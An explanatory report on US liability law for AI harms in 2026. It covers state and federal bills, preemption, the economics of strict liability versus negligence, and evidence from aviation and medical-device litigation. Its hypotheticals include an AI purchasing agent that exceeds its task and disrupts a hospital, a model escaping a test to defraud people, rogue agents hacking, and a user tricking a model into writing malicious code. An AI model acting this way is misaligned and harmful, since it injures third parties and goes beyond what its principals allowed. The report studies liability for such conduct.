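Victims would still need evidence of what the model did, and the developer or deployer usually holds the logs. None of the Rhode Island bills requires anyone to keep them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers preserve logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case. But the bill also requires victims to prove that the AI model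 was defective and tells courts to consider the developer's testing and safety protocols, so liability would again depend partly on the developer's care. Rhode Island could adopt the record-keeping rule without the defect test.

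## What have other states and Congress proposed, and could federal law override the states?

Outside California, some proposals would shield AI developers from lawsuits, while others would let victims sue over AI much as they would over a defective car. Colorado instead created duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and only the state can enforce them. Congress could override state laws on AI, including tort law, but it has not done so. The main House draft to limit the states would have still allowed ordinary tort claims.

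### Shields for developers

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would give developers of frontier models unusually broad protection from liability. A developer could be liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

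Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that tested its model carelessly and missed the danger would be negligent but not reckless, so the shield would protect it.

In return, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. The bill doesn't set a minimum standard of safety. The developer also doesn't have to publish either document if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, wrote that the bill has no measure to enforce the protocol. That is slightly unfair, because a developer that broke its protocol before release would lose the shield. But it could ignore the protocol after release, when most of the harm would probably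 happen, and keep the shield.

The threshold also has the strange effect that if a carelessly released model seriously injures 99 people, they can all sue the developer for negligence, but if it seriously injures 100, none of them can. The patient in the hospital example would keep every claim, because one injury is below the threshold. But the same flaw could lead purchasing agents to disrupt hospitals across the country, seriously injuring 100 patients. If that interference would have been a crime had a person done it, each patient would lose the negligence claim against the developer and would have to sue the businesses that used the agents.

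OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Wired, quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), saw this as a change of strategy, since the company had mostly opposed bills that might make it liable. Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This is an exaggeration, because the liability shield covers only critical harms. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report dangerous incidents. Munis reports that SB 3261 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

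Anat Lior, the law professor who compared AI developers with employers, told Munis that the law typically holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. By that standard, SB 3444 is very lenient, because it protects developers even when a victim can prove negligence. Gabriel Weil, who helped design one of the Rhode Island strict liability bills, called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll may overstate opposition, since the group opposed the bill and few people would favour an "exemption" without hearing what the public gets in return.

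SB 3444 was still in committee in late March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), and experts predicted in April that it would fail. Shortly before June, Illinois passed a new frontier model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal shield in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that developers would disclose their training data and evaluation methods in exchange for protection from lawsuits when professionals use their systems. A doctor who misread an AI-generated treatment plan would still be liable. But if the doctor reasonably relied on the plan, the patient might have nobody to sue.

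Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tentatively endorsed the bill but objected that a company could accept liability and keep its information secret. That seems less troubling for victims, who could still sue such a company. Like the early version of California's SB 813, the bill has victims give up legal claims in exchange for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

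### AI as a product

Bills in Illinois and New York would expand liability rather than limit it. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, they would treat an AI system as a defective product if it is unreasonably dangerous, lacks adequate warnings or causes harm through its design. That would largely settle whether software is a product, which judges have so far decided case by case.

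The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would do this nationally. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It covers almost all AI systems, not just frontier models, and lets a victim sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
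- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The definition of "design" includes training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that unplanned behaviour falls outside the design.

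Under the bill, a victim claiming careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California product liability law is more favorable to claimants, since *Barker* puts the burden of justifying the design on the maker. The bill also lets a court infer a defect without identifying it, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't caused solely by something else. This would help someone suing over a model that even its developer can't explain. Oddly, both rules apply only to the careless-design claim. The bill doesn't define a defect for the strict liability claim, so judges would have to choose a test.

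In the hospital example, the patient could sue the developer under the AI LEAD Act and ask the court to infer a defect, since a properly designed purchasing agent does not ordinarily interfere with a stranger's ordering system. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the wholesaler could get itself dismissed from that suit unless the wholesaler had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. Poor supervision would not prevent dismissal, but the patient could still sue the wholesaler for ordinary negligence under state law.

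The hospital might have a recognised loss under the bill but no right to sue over it. The bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which would seem to remove the obstacle that defeated the businesses in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, and its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue gives it to government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. Federal courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being, which would exclude a hospital company. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and could fix it by changing one word.

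The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute, whose model state bill addresses the same problem, says frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to other businesses. Under such terms, a small deployer can have to pay for a flaw it could not detect or fix.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much larger 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, includes a section with the same headings as the AI LEAD Act. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, the draft would also impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law.

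### Colorado's rules for high-risk AI

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A company that followed the law's detailed requirements, which for deployers included risk management, would get a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Although the law used the language of negligence, only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so victims gained no new claim. A rejected job applicant would still have had to sue under existing discrimination law.

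Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing mainly that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended discrimination while exempting some efforts to increase diversity.

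In May, before the law took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to start in January 2027. Courts will therefore probably never rule fully on the objections to the original version. The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and relies on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, and a chance to correct errors and ask for human review. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Neither version would be likely to cover the purchasing agent in the hospital example, and nor would California's AB 1018.

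### How federal law displaces state tort law

Preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing a preemption clause into a statute. Courts can also find implied preemption if Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject, if a company could not obey both laws, or if state law would frustrate a federal purpose.

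Federal law can preempt tort claims too, because a verdict against a company can push it to change its product just as a regulation can. Whether it does depends heavily on the federal statute's exact wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute barring states from adding "requirements" for certain approved medical devices blocked many injured patients' claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat safety equipment. The court still let a man bring a tort claim over his wife's death from a boat propeller strike, because those words most naturally referred to statutes and regulations.

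An executive order alone generally cannot displace state law. The president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to do so, and a federal agency can preempt state law only under powers Congress gave it.

President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and restrict some broadband funding for the states that had them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider preempting some state rules, and asked officials to draft legislation for Congress. The order criticised Colorado's AI law by name. When the Justice Department challenged that law, it relied on equal protection because Congress had passed no AI statute that the law could conflict with.

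### Would the Great American AI Act have blocked tort claims?

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the announcement of the Anthropic model Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her. They released their draft in June 2026.

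Under the draft bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report critical incidents, and hire licensed auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models." The ban would not apply to common law remedies, laws of general applicability, or laws on the use or deployment of AI.

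Ordinary negligence and product liability claims would therefore survive. The patient in the hospital example could still sue both companies under the same rules as before. The chatbot statutes, SB 243 and SB 1119, would probably survive too, because they regulate how operators make chatbots available. SB 53 almost certainly would not survive, so a claimant could no longer use a breach of it to seek a presumption of negligence, but might point to a breach of the similar federal duties instead. The draft would also give auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by the models they had audited, so a claimant could not sue an auditor for carelessly missing a flaw that led to such a loss.

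It is harder to say whether federal law could override state liability statutes. Rhode Island's H 5224 was neither common law nor a law of general applicability, since it applied only to developers of very large models. A developer could argue that the bill targeted development by making some models more expensive to build. The state could reply that the bill did not regulate training and made developers pay only for what their models did in use. The state's argument seems better, but if a court rejected it, judges could still adopt strict liability for AI agents while elected legislatures could not. AB 316 should be safer from federal override because it covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, and only limits what they can argue in court.

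A developer might also claim implied preemption, arguing that a jury should not punish it for following a framework that a licensed auditor had approved. It could cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a car without a driver's airbag, even though the federal safety statute preserved common law liability. But in *Geier* regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice between safety devices. A duty to publish a safety framework does not stop a developer from taking extra precautions, so the argument would probably fail unless the final rules were much more specific.

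The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model provisions in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support.

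In September, Senate negotiators were still considering preemption. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether it would also have overridden tort claims would depend on its wording, as the different outcomes in *Riegel* and *Sprietsma* show.

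### The SAFE AI Act and other bills on agents

By December, the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer measures, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act matters most to victims because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the text on December 2. Jacobs had described an earlier outline as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

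This clause addresses the same gap as the Rhode Island bills. It fits the patient in the hospital example well, because the patient was a third party and nobody intended the agent to interfere. As the Rhode Island bills show, much would still depend on details such as whether lost revenue counts as harm, whether a careless user's conduct relieves the developer of liability, and what defences the developer has. The first of these could decide whether the hospital recovers its $5 million. Any claim might also have to wait, because most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

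Other members of Congress have become interested in liability for agents. In October, Trahan released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to encourage them to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

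None of this is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make broad preemption less likely. But President Trump could veto a bill that left the states free to regulate.

### One national rule, or many?

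The usual argument for a national rule is that companies should not have to comply with a patchwork of state laws. This argument is strongest for rules on AI development. A company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily build different versions for Colorado and Texas. The strictest large state may therefore set the standard for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators. Preparing separate reports and audits for fifty states would also cost money without necessarily making anyone safer.

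The argument is weaker for liability. Carmakers also sell the same model nationwide, and they have long faced tort rules that vary by state. Companies can insure against those differences, and a state's liability rule does not usually require them to file anything or seek approval. Even some supporters of preemption accept this distinction between regulation and liability. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state AI regulation, but also sought to "clarify and reinforce the common law". But Ball's separate certification plan would have protected developers from some tort claims.

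Supporters of state action argue that Congress is slow and might replace strong laws with weak ones. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. States can also test different approaches. Colorado changed its law before it took effect, which would have been harder in Congress. A mistake in one state's liability rule also affects fewer people than a mistake in a national rule.

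Legislators can learn less from state experiments about the rarest harms than about common ones. If Rhode Island adopted strict liability and Illinois adopted a liability shield, legislators might see differences in chatbot injuries within a few years, but they would learn little about how either rule affected the chance of a catastrophe. Because the same developers would be responding to both rules at once, it would also be hard to attribute a change in how they built their models to either state's rule.

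## Does strict liability make developers safer than negligence does?

In theory, strict liability has two advantages over negligence. Developers have to consider the harm that would remain after reasonable precautions when they decide what to release, and they have a reason to take precautions that a court would never learn about. In practice, both advantages can disappear. No American state has applied strict liability to frontier developers, so the evidence comes from other industries, where heavy liability has sometimes held back new products without making existing ones measurably safer.

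### Why both rules lead to the same test

The standard theory comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). A later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), gives the simplest version, for accidents that only the injurer can prevent. A firm spends x on care, an accident causes a loss of L, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm spends more. The best amount of care for society, x*, minimises the total cost, x + p(x)L. It usually leaves some risk, because at some point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability).

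A strictly liable firm pays for its own care and for every accident it causes, so its costs are also x + p(x)L and it chooses x*. Suppose courts applying negligence require firms to spend exactly x* on care. A firm that spends less must pay for its accidents, which costs it more overall than complying would. A firm that spends more gains nothing, because spending x* already frees it from liability. A firm facing negligence therefore chooses x* too.

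If a developer's untested purchasing agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, the expected harm is $2 million a year. A test costing $0.6 million would cut the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $0.5 million. The test is worth running because it would lower the total cost from $2 million to $1.1 million.

The developer runs the test under either rule because testing costs it less than not testing. If it doesn't test, it pays $2 million under both rules. If it does, it pays $1.1 million under strict liability and $0.6 million under negligence. Victims of an untested agent might be able to collect only when the test would have prevented the accident, which is three times in four, but skipping the test would still cost the developer $1.5 million in expected damages.

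This result assumes that courts judge care perfectly. Under strict liability, a court only has to establish the harm and who caused it, but under negligence it must also determine x* and what the developer did. If courts don't know that a useful test exists, a developer can skip it without being found negligent. If the standard is unpredictable, a developer may take too much care to avoid a mistaken finding of negligence. Both errors seem likely with AI, since experts still disagree about which tests are adequate.

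### Whether to release the product at all

Shavell's 1980 article mainly contributed a distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. His example was drivers, who sometimes hit pedestrians even when they drive carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for those accidents, so they will go for a drive on a whim even if the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure. Courts could correct this only by deciding how many miles each person ought to drive, which they can't realistically do. For an AI developer, the equivalent choices include whether to release a product, how soon, and to how many customers.

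In the example, $0.5 million of expected harm remains after the test. Victims bear that loss under negligence, while the developer pays for it under strict liability. Suppose the product earns $0.8 million a year before testing and liability costs. Under negligence, the developer makes $0.2 million and releases it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $0.3 million, so it withholds the product. If the product's total value to everyone is $0.8 million, withholding it is the right decision, because release would create that value at a cost of $1.1 million.

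Strict liability can reduce a risky activity without ending it. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who must pay for every pedestrian they injure raise their fares, so passengers take fewer rides. A strictly liable developer could similarly charge more for an agent that can reach other companies' systems than for one that drafts emails.

The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the firm, like the patient in the hospital example. Customers who understand a product's risks consider them when deciding how much to buy, so they buy the right amount under either rule. If they misjudge the risks, they do so only under strict liability. This assumes that money can make up for the harm, which it can't for a death. Chatbot users are customers, but many probably have little idea how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

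Courts could try to get the same result under negligence by requiring more care than x*. Shavell showed that the best negligence standard would usually be stricter than x* because the added expense discourages some of the activity. But the stricter standard does this by making firms buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

In this theory, strict liability covers all the harm that an activity causes. The Rhode Island bills are milder because they excuse the developer when its model behaves as a careful person would. If half of the remaining accidents were excused this way, the developer in the example would bear only $0.25 million of expected harm. It would still withhold the product, though it would now lose just $0.05 million by releasing it. If two-thirds were excused, it would release the product.

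### When other people benefit

The answer changes if the product also brings $0.5 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as fewer drugs expiring in warehouses or other companies learning from the design. The product is now worth $1.3 million against costs of $1.1 million, so withholding it wastes $0.2 million a year. The developer would still withhold it under strict liability but would release it under negligence.

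However, negligence produces that result by luck, because the harm the developer ignores happens to equal the benefits it can't collect. If the remaining harm were $0.9 million, the developer would still release the product under negligence, and society would lose $0.2 million.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that the government should pay for the wider benefits directly. With a $0.5 million subsidy, the strictly liable developer would make $0.2 million and release the product, and its victims would still receive compensation. Under negligence, the victims in effect provide the subsidy, and the subsidy is larger for more dangerous products. This is a good answer in principle, but someone would have to measure the benefits, and a legislature that had just made AI companies strictly liable might not want to subsidise them too.

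Ball makes a broader version of the objection in the paper that proposed certification in exchange for legal protection. Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks, whose providers rarely have to pay when customers misuse them. Ball argues that making AI developers pay for all misuse would, at the extreme, be like making them bear "the negative externalities of civilization itself". But Ball accepts that a developer could and probably should face liability if its model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. The purchasing agent in the hospital example is closer to that case, because nobody misused it.

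### Precautions that a court cannot see

Suppose the developer could also spend $0.1 million on a precaution that no court can observe, such as giving engineers time to investigate an odd result that the formal test didn't require them to explain. The precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6% and expected harm from $0.5 million to $0.3 million, so it saves twice what it costs.

A strictly liable developer gets that saving, so it takes the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that has run the required test already owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so spending the extra $0.1 million would save it nothing.

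Even with the precaution, the product that earns $0.8 million would lose money under strict liability, because its costs would be $1 million. The precaution does make a difference for a more profitable product. The table assumes that the precaution is available in every case.

| Product | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $0.8 million, no wider benefits | Released without the precaution; society loses $0.3 million | Withheld |
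| Earns $0.8 million, with $0.5 million of wider benefits | Released without the precaution; society gains $0.2 million | Withheld |
| Earns $1.2 million, no wider benefits | Released without the precaution; society gains $0.1 million | Released with the precaution; society gains $0.2 million |

The best outcome in the middle row would be to release the product with the precaution, for a gain of $0.3 million, but neither rule produces it.

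Safety research raises the same problem on a larger scale. Shavell pointed out that firms tend to neglect anything the standard of care leaves out, such as research into safety technology. A claimant can complain that a developer skipped a test its competitors run, but hardly that it failed to use a method nobody has invented. This matters a great deal for AI because developers still lack reliable ways to explain why a model acted as it did or to keep an agent within its instructions. Reasonable care can only require today's imperfect methods, and a developer that uses them may owe nothing for accidents that those methods fail to prevent. Under negligence, a developer could even increase its exposure to liability by discovering a cheap new safeguard, because the next claimant could accuse the developer of not installing it.

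Strict liability gives developers a financial incentive to fund safety research, but that incentive can be too weak when the research also benefits other developers. For example, a method that costs $300,000 to develop might save each of five developers $200,000 in expected harm. It would be worth $1 million in total, yet no single developer would fund it unless it could charge the others. Public funding or a joint research body would address this problem better than any liability rule.

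Insurance can also weaken the incentive. Shavell notes that if an insurer can see how careful a firm is, it will charge the firm less for taking care, which keeps the incentive intact. But an insurer may not be able to see the $0.1 million precaution any better than a court can, and a developer with full cover at a fixed premium would have no financial reason to take it. Insurers commonly deal with this by covering only part of the loss, so strict liability for AI would probably work best if developers had to bear some of the risk.

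### No reward for visible compliance

A better version of TechNet's objection about safety incentives is that strict liability does little to encourage useful conduct that doesn't reduce a developer's own accidents. For example, Ball wants developers to publish information about their models and let the government test them before release. Ball's certification system would reward both with protection from some lawsuits.

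Legislators can require such conduct directly, as California already does with published safety frameworks. But when the law rewards what outsiders can see, a developer worried about negligence claims might spend $100,000 on a polished report about its existing test rather than on a precaution that would prevent more accidents. The developer may also discourage staff from writing down their concerns, because a memo about a danger helps a claimant prove that the company foresaw it. Strict liability makes such a memo less damaging, though it could still support a claim for punitive damages.

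### Careless users and the small-plane studies

The simplest model assumes that only the injurer can prevent accidents, as in Shavell's example of a surgeon who performs the wrong operation on an anaesthetised patient. The patient in the hospital example is almost as helpless, but the hospital could have kept more of the drug in stock. It would have less reason to do so if the developer always paid for the harm.

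The usual solution is to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless. That encourages victims to take care, but it doesn't affect how much of a risky activity they engage in. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Legislators therefore have to choose which side's activity they most want to limit. With rogue agents, that is presumably the developer's, since the victims may be hospitals, which should not have to treat fewer patients.

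The wholesaler is neither the developer nor a victim, and its behaviour depends on whether it can still be sued. If developers are strictly liable and deployers remain liable for ordinary negligence, the wholesaler still has reason to supervise the agent.

Small aircraft provide the best evidence that manufacturers' liability can make users careless. A 1994 federal law exempted manufacturers from product liability claims over small planes once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cut-off to study accidents and the behaviour of owners and pilots. The end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's post about the results on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The manufacturers had built these planes decades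 earlier and no longer controlled them, so the improvement most likely came from owners and pilots taking more care.

The study's design is persuasive, but pilots have far more control over a crash than most people have over an AI accident. The economist Kip Viscusi reported that pilot error caused 85% of accidents, even though victims or their survivors sued the aircraft companies after 90% of crashes. Pilots and owners, or their families, also stood to receive compensation, whereas a business that uses an AI agent receives none when the agent injures a stranger. The study is therefore more relevant to chatbot users than to the hospital's patient, and it gives some support to Rhode Island's decision in 2025 to confine its strict liability bills to non-users.

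*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), an earlier aviation study, found that manufacturers' liability costs made flying more dangerous by reducing sales of new planes. Those costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. High interest rates and a recession also hurt aircraft sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole decline.

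AI developers can withdraw an old model from their own servers, which aircraft makers could not do with a plane they had sold. The comparison with homebuilt planes is more worrying, because if strict liability made frontier models expensive, some businesses would switch to models that anyone can download, whose makers may be out of a court's reach.

### Litigation costs

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that for every dollar victims receive in product cases, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Ball cites estimates that about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, which pays claims without an ordinary lawsuit. Insurance would compensate victims more cheaply, so strict liability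 has to justify its cost mainly by preventing accidents.

In the example, legal costs might outweigh the gain from strict liability. The product that earns $1.2 million causes $0.3 million of expected harm under strict liability. If lawyers cost as much as the damages, they would add another $0.3 million a year, more than the $0.1 million society gains from the hidden precaution.

That comparison is too harsh on strict liability because it assumes that negligence produces no lawsuits. People do sue careful companies, and courts sometimes find against them. Shavell expects strict liability to produce more cases but cheaper ones, since the two sides don't have to argue about whether the defendant was careful, and he doesn't think theory can show which rule costs less overall. A single $50 million claim should also cost less to litigate, per dollar claimed, than thousands of small ones. The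 saving from not arguing about care would be smaller under a statute like Rhode Island's, where the two sides would still argue over whether a human would have been negligent.

### Does liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of several widely sold products and found no measurable safety gain from product liability. In an earlier and more general study, the law professor George Priest looked at accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits increased greatly, and also detected no effect. His figures covered broad categories of accidents, many of which had nothing to do with products, so a small improvement might not have shown up.

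Their explanation is that customers and regulators already push companies to make popular products safe. For example, they say carmakers began fitting electronic stability control, the feature missing from the pickup in *Kim v. Toyota*, partly because buyers wanted it. This reasoning applies less well to AI, which is regulated much less than cars or medicines. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by buying from someone else. The patient in the hospital example is also a stranger in this sense.

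Viscusi (2012) is more pessimistic in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* He cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state laws limiting tort claims to a net 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting road deaths. But those laws included caps on damages for pain and suffering as well as changes to product liability, so the study is weak evidence about whether companies should have to pay only when they are at fault.

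### What liability did to innovation

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average firm, liability costs increased research spending relative to sales by 15%.

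Cause and effect are hard to separate here, as Viscusi later acknowledged, because companies that launch many new products may also attract more lawsuits. Research spending also doesn't necessarily improve safety, since an AI developer could spend the money on making its models more capable. Still, courts have publicly awarded so little against frontier developers that these companies are probably at the low end of the liability range, where more liability was associated with more innovation.

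The clearest evidence of harm to innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had far more money. Alarmed by the lawsuits, other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, to measure the effect on other implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Patents by American firms fell more than those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United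 States. Polymer patents didn't fall noticeably, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability in 1998, and implant patents began to recover four or five years later.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure doesn't subtract any benefit from avoiding implants that might have failed. They suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many start-ups that would go bankrupt if they faced a big claim. A frontier developer might, for example, refuse to let anyone use its model for hospital supplies.

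The implant case is a better argument against suing chipmakers or cloud providers than against suing developers. DuPont sold a general-purpose material and had no part in designing the implants, so making it pay could do little to improve them. A frontier developer trains the model whose behaviour causes the harm and can often change it. The developer is also unlikely to stop offering agents altogether, because they are a central part of its business.

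Lawsuits against the makers themselves had milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major sets of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While defending one, a company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Its other categories were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and its applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

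To test whether lawsuits were causing the decline, Galasso and Luo used two factors that affected the likelihood of lawsuits for reasons unrelated to a company's plans. One was *Riegel*, the 2008 Supreme Court decision that blocked many claims over approved devices. The other was a set of injury reports that regulators had kept out of their public database. Both tests supported the original finding.

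These studies compare higher with lower liability under product rules that mix strict liability and negligence, and none of them compares the two directly. They also cover industries where a seven-year delay is damaging but survivable, whereas an AI product can become obsolete within a year.

The liability rule may affect one cause of the delay. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change may suggest that the original was defective. An AI developer given the same advice might hesitate to fix a model that is still injuring people. It would have much less reason to wait under a rule that made it pay whether or not the model was defective.

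## Which AI harms, and which companies, should strict liability cover?

Few writers want strict liability for every harm that involves AI. The strongest case is for making developers pay when an AI agent does something unprompted that physically harms a stranger. The case is weaker when a user misuses a model, and weakest for discrimination, where proving carelessness is rarely the victim's biggest problem.

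Three incidents help compare the main proposals. The first is the hospital example. In the second, a user tricks a model into writing malicious code and uses it to shut down a clinic's computers, which injures a patient. In the third, an employer screens job applicants with a tool that marks down women.

| What strict liability would cover | Agent harms a stranger unprompted | User misuses a model | Biased hiring tool |
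|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Perhaps, if courts accept the label | Probably not | No |
| Wrongs that an AI commits as a kind of employee | Only if the agent was still doing its job | Only if the model itself behaved wrongly | Yes, but this adds little to existing law |
| Failures of the system as a whole | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Drift away from the user's goal | Only if the agent abandoned its task | No, unless the model was defective | Mostly no |

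### Is building frontier AI like keeping a tiger?

The owner of a pet tiger must pay if it injures a neighbour, even if the cage was secure. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to keeping a tiger or blasting, and argues that it should carry the same liability.

The usual test for an abnormally dangerous activity comes from section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. An activity meets the test if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not "of common usage". Courts don't have to follow a restatement, and California courts have mostly used the older *Restatement (Second)*, which treats common usage as one of six factors to weigh.

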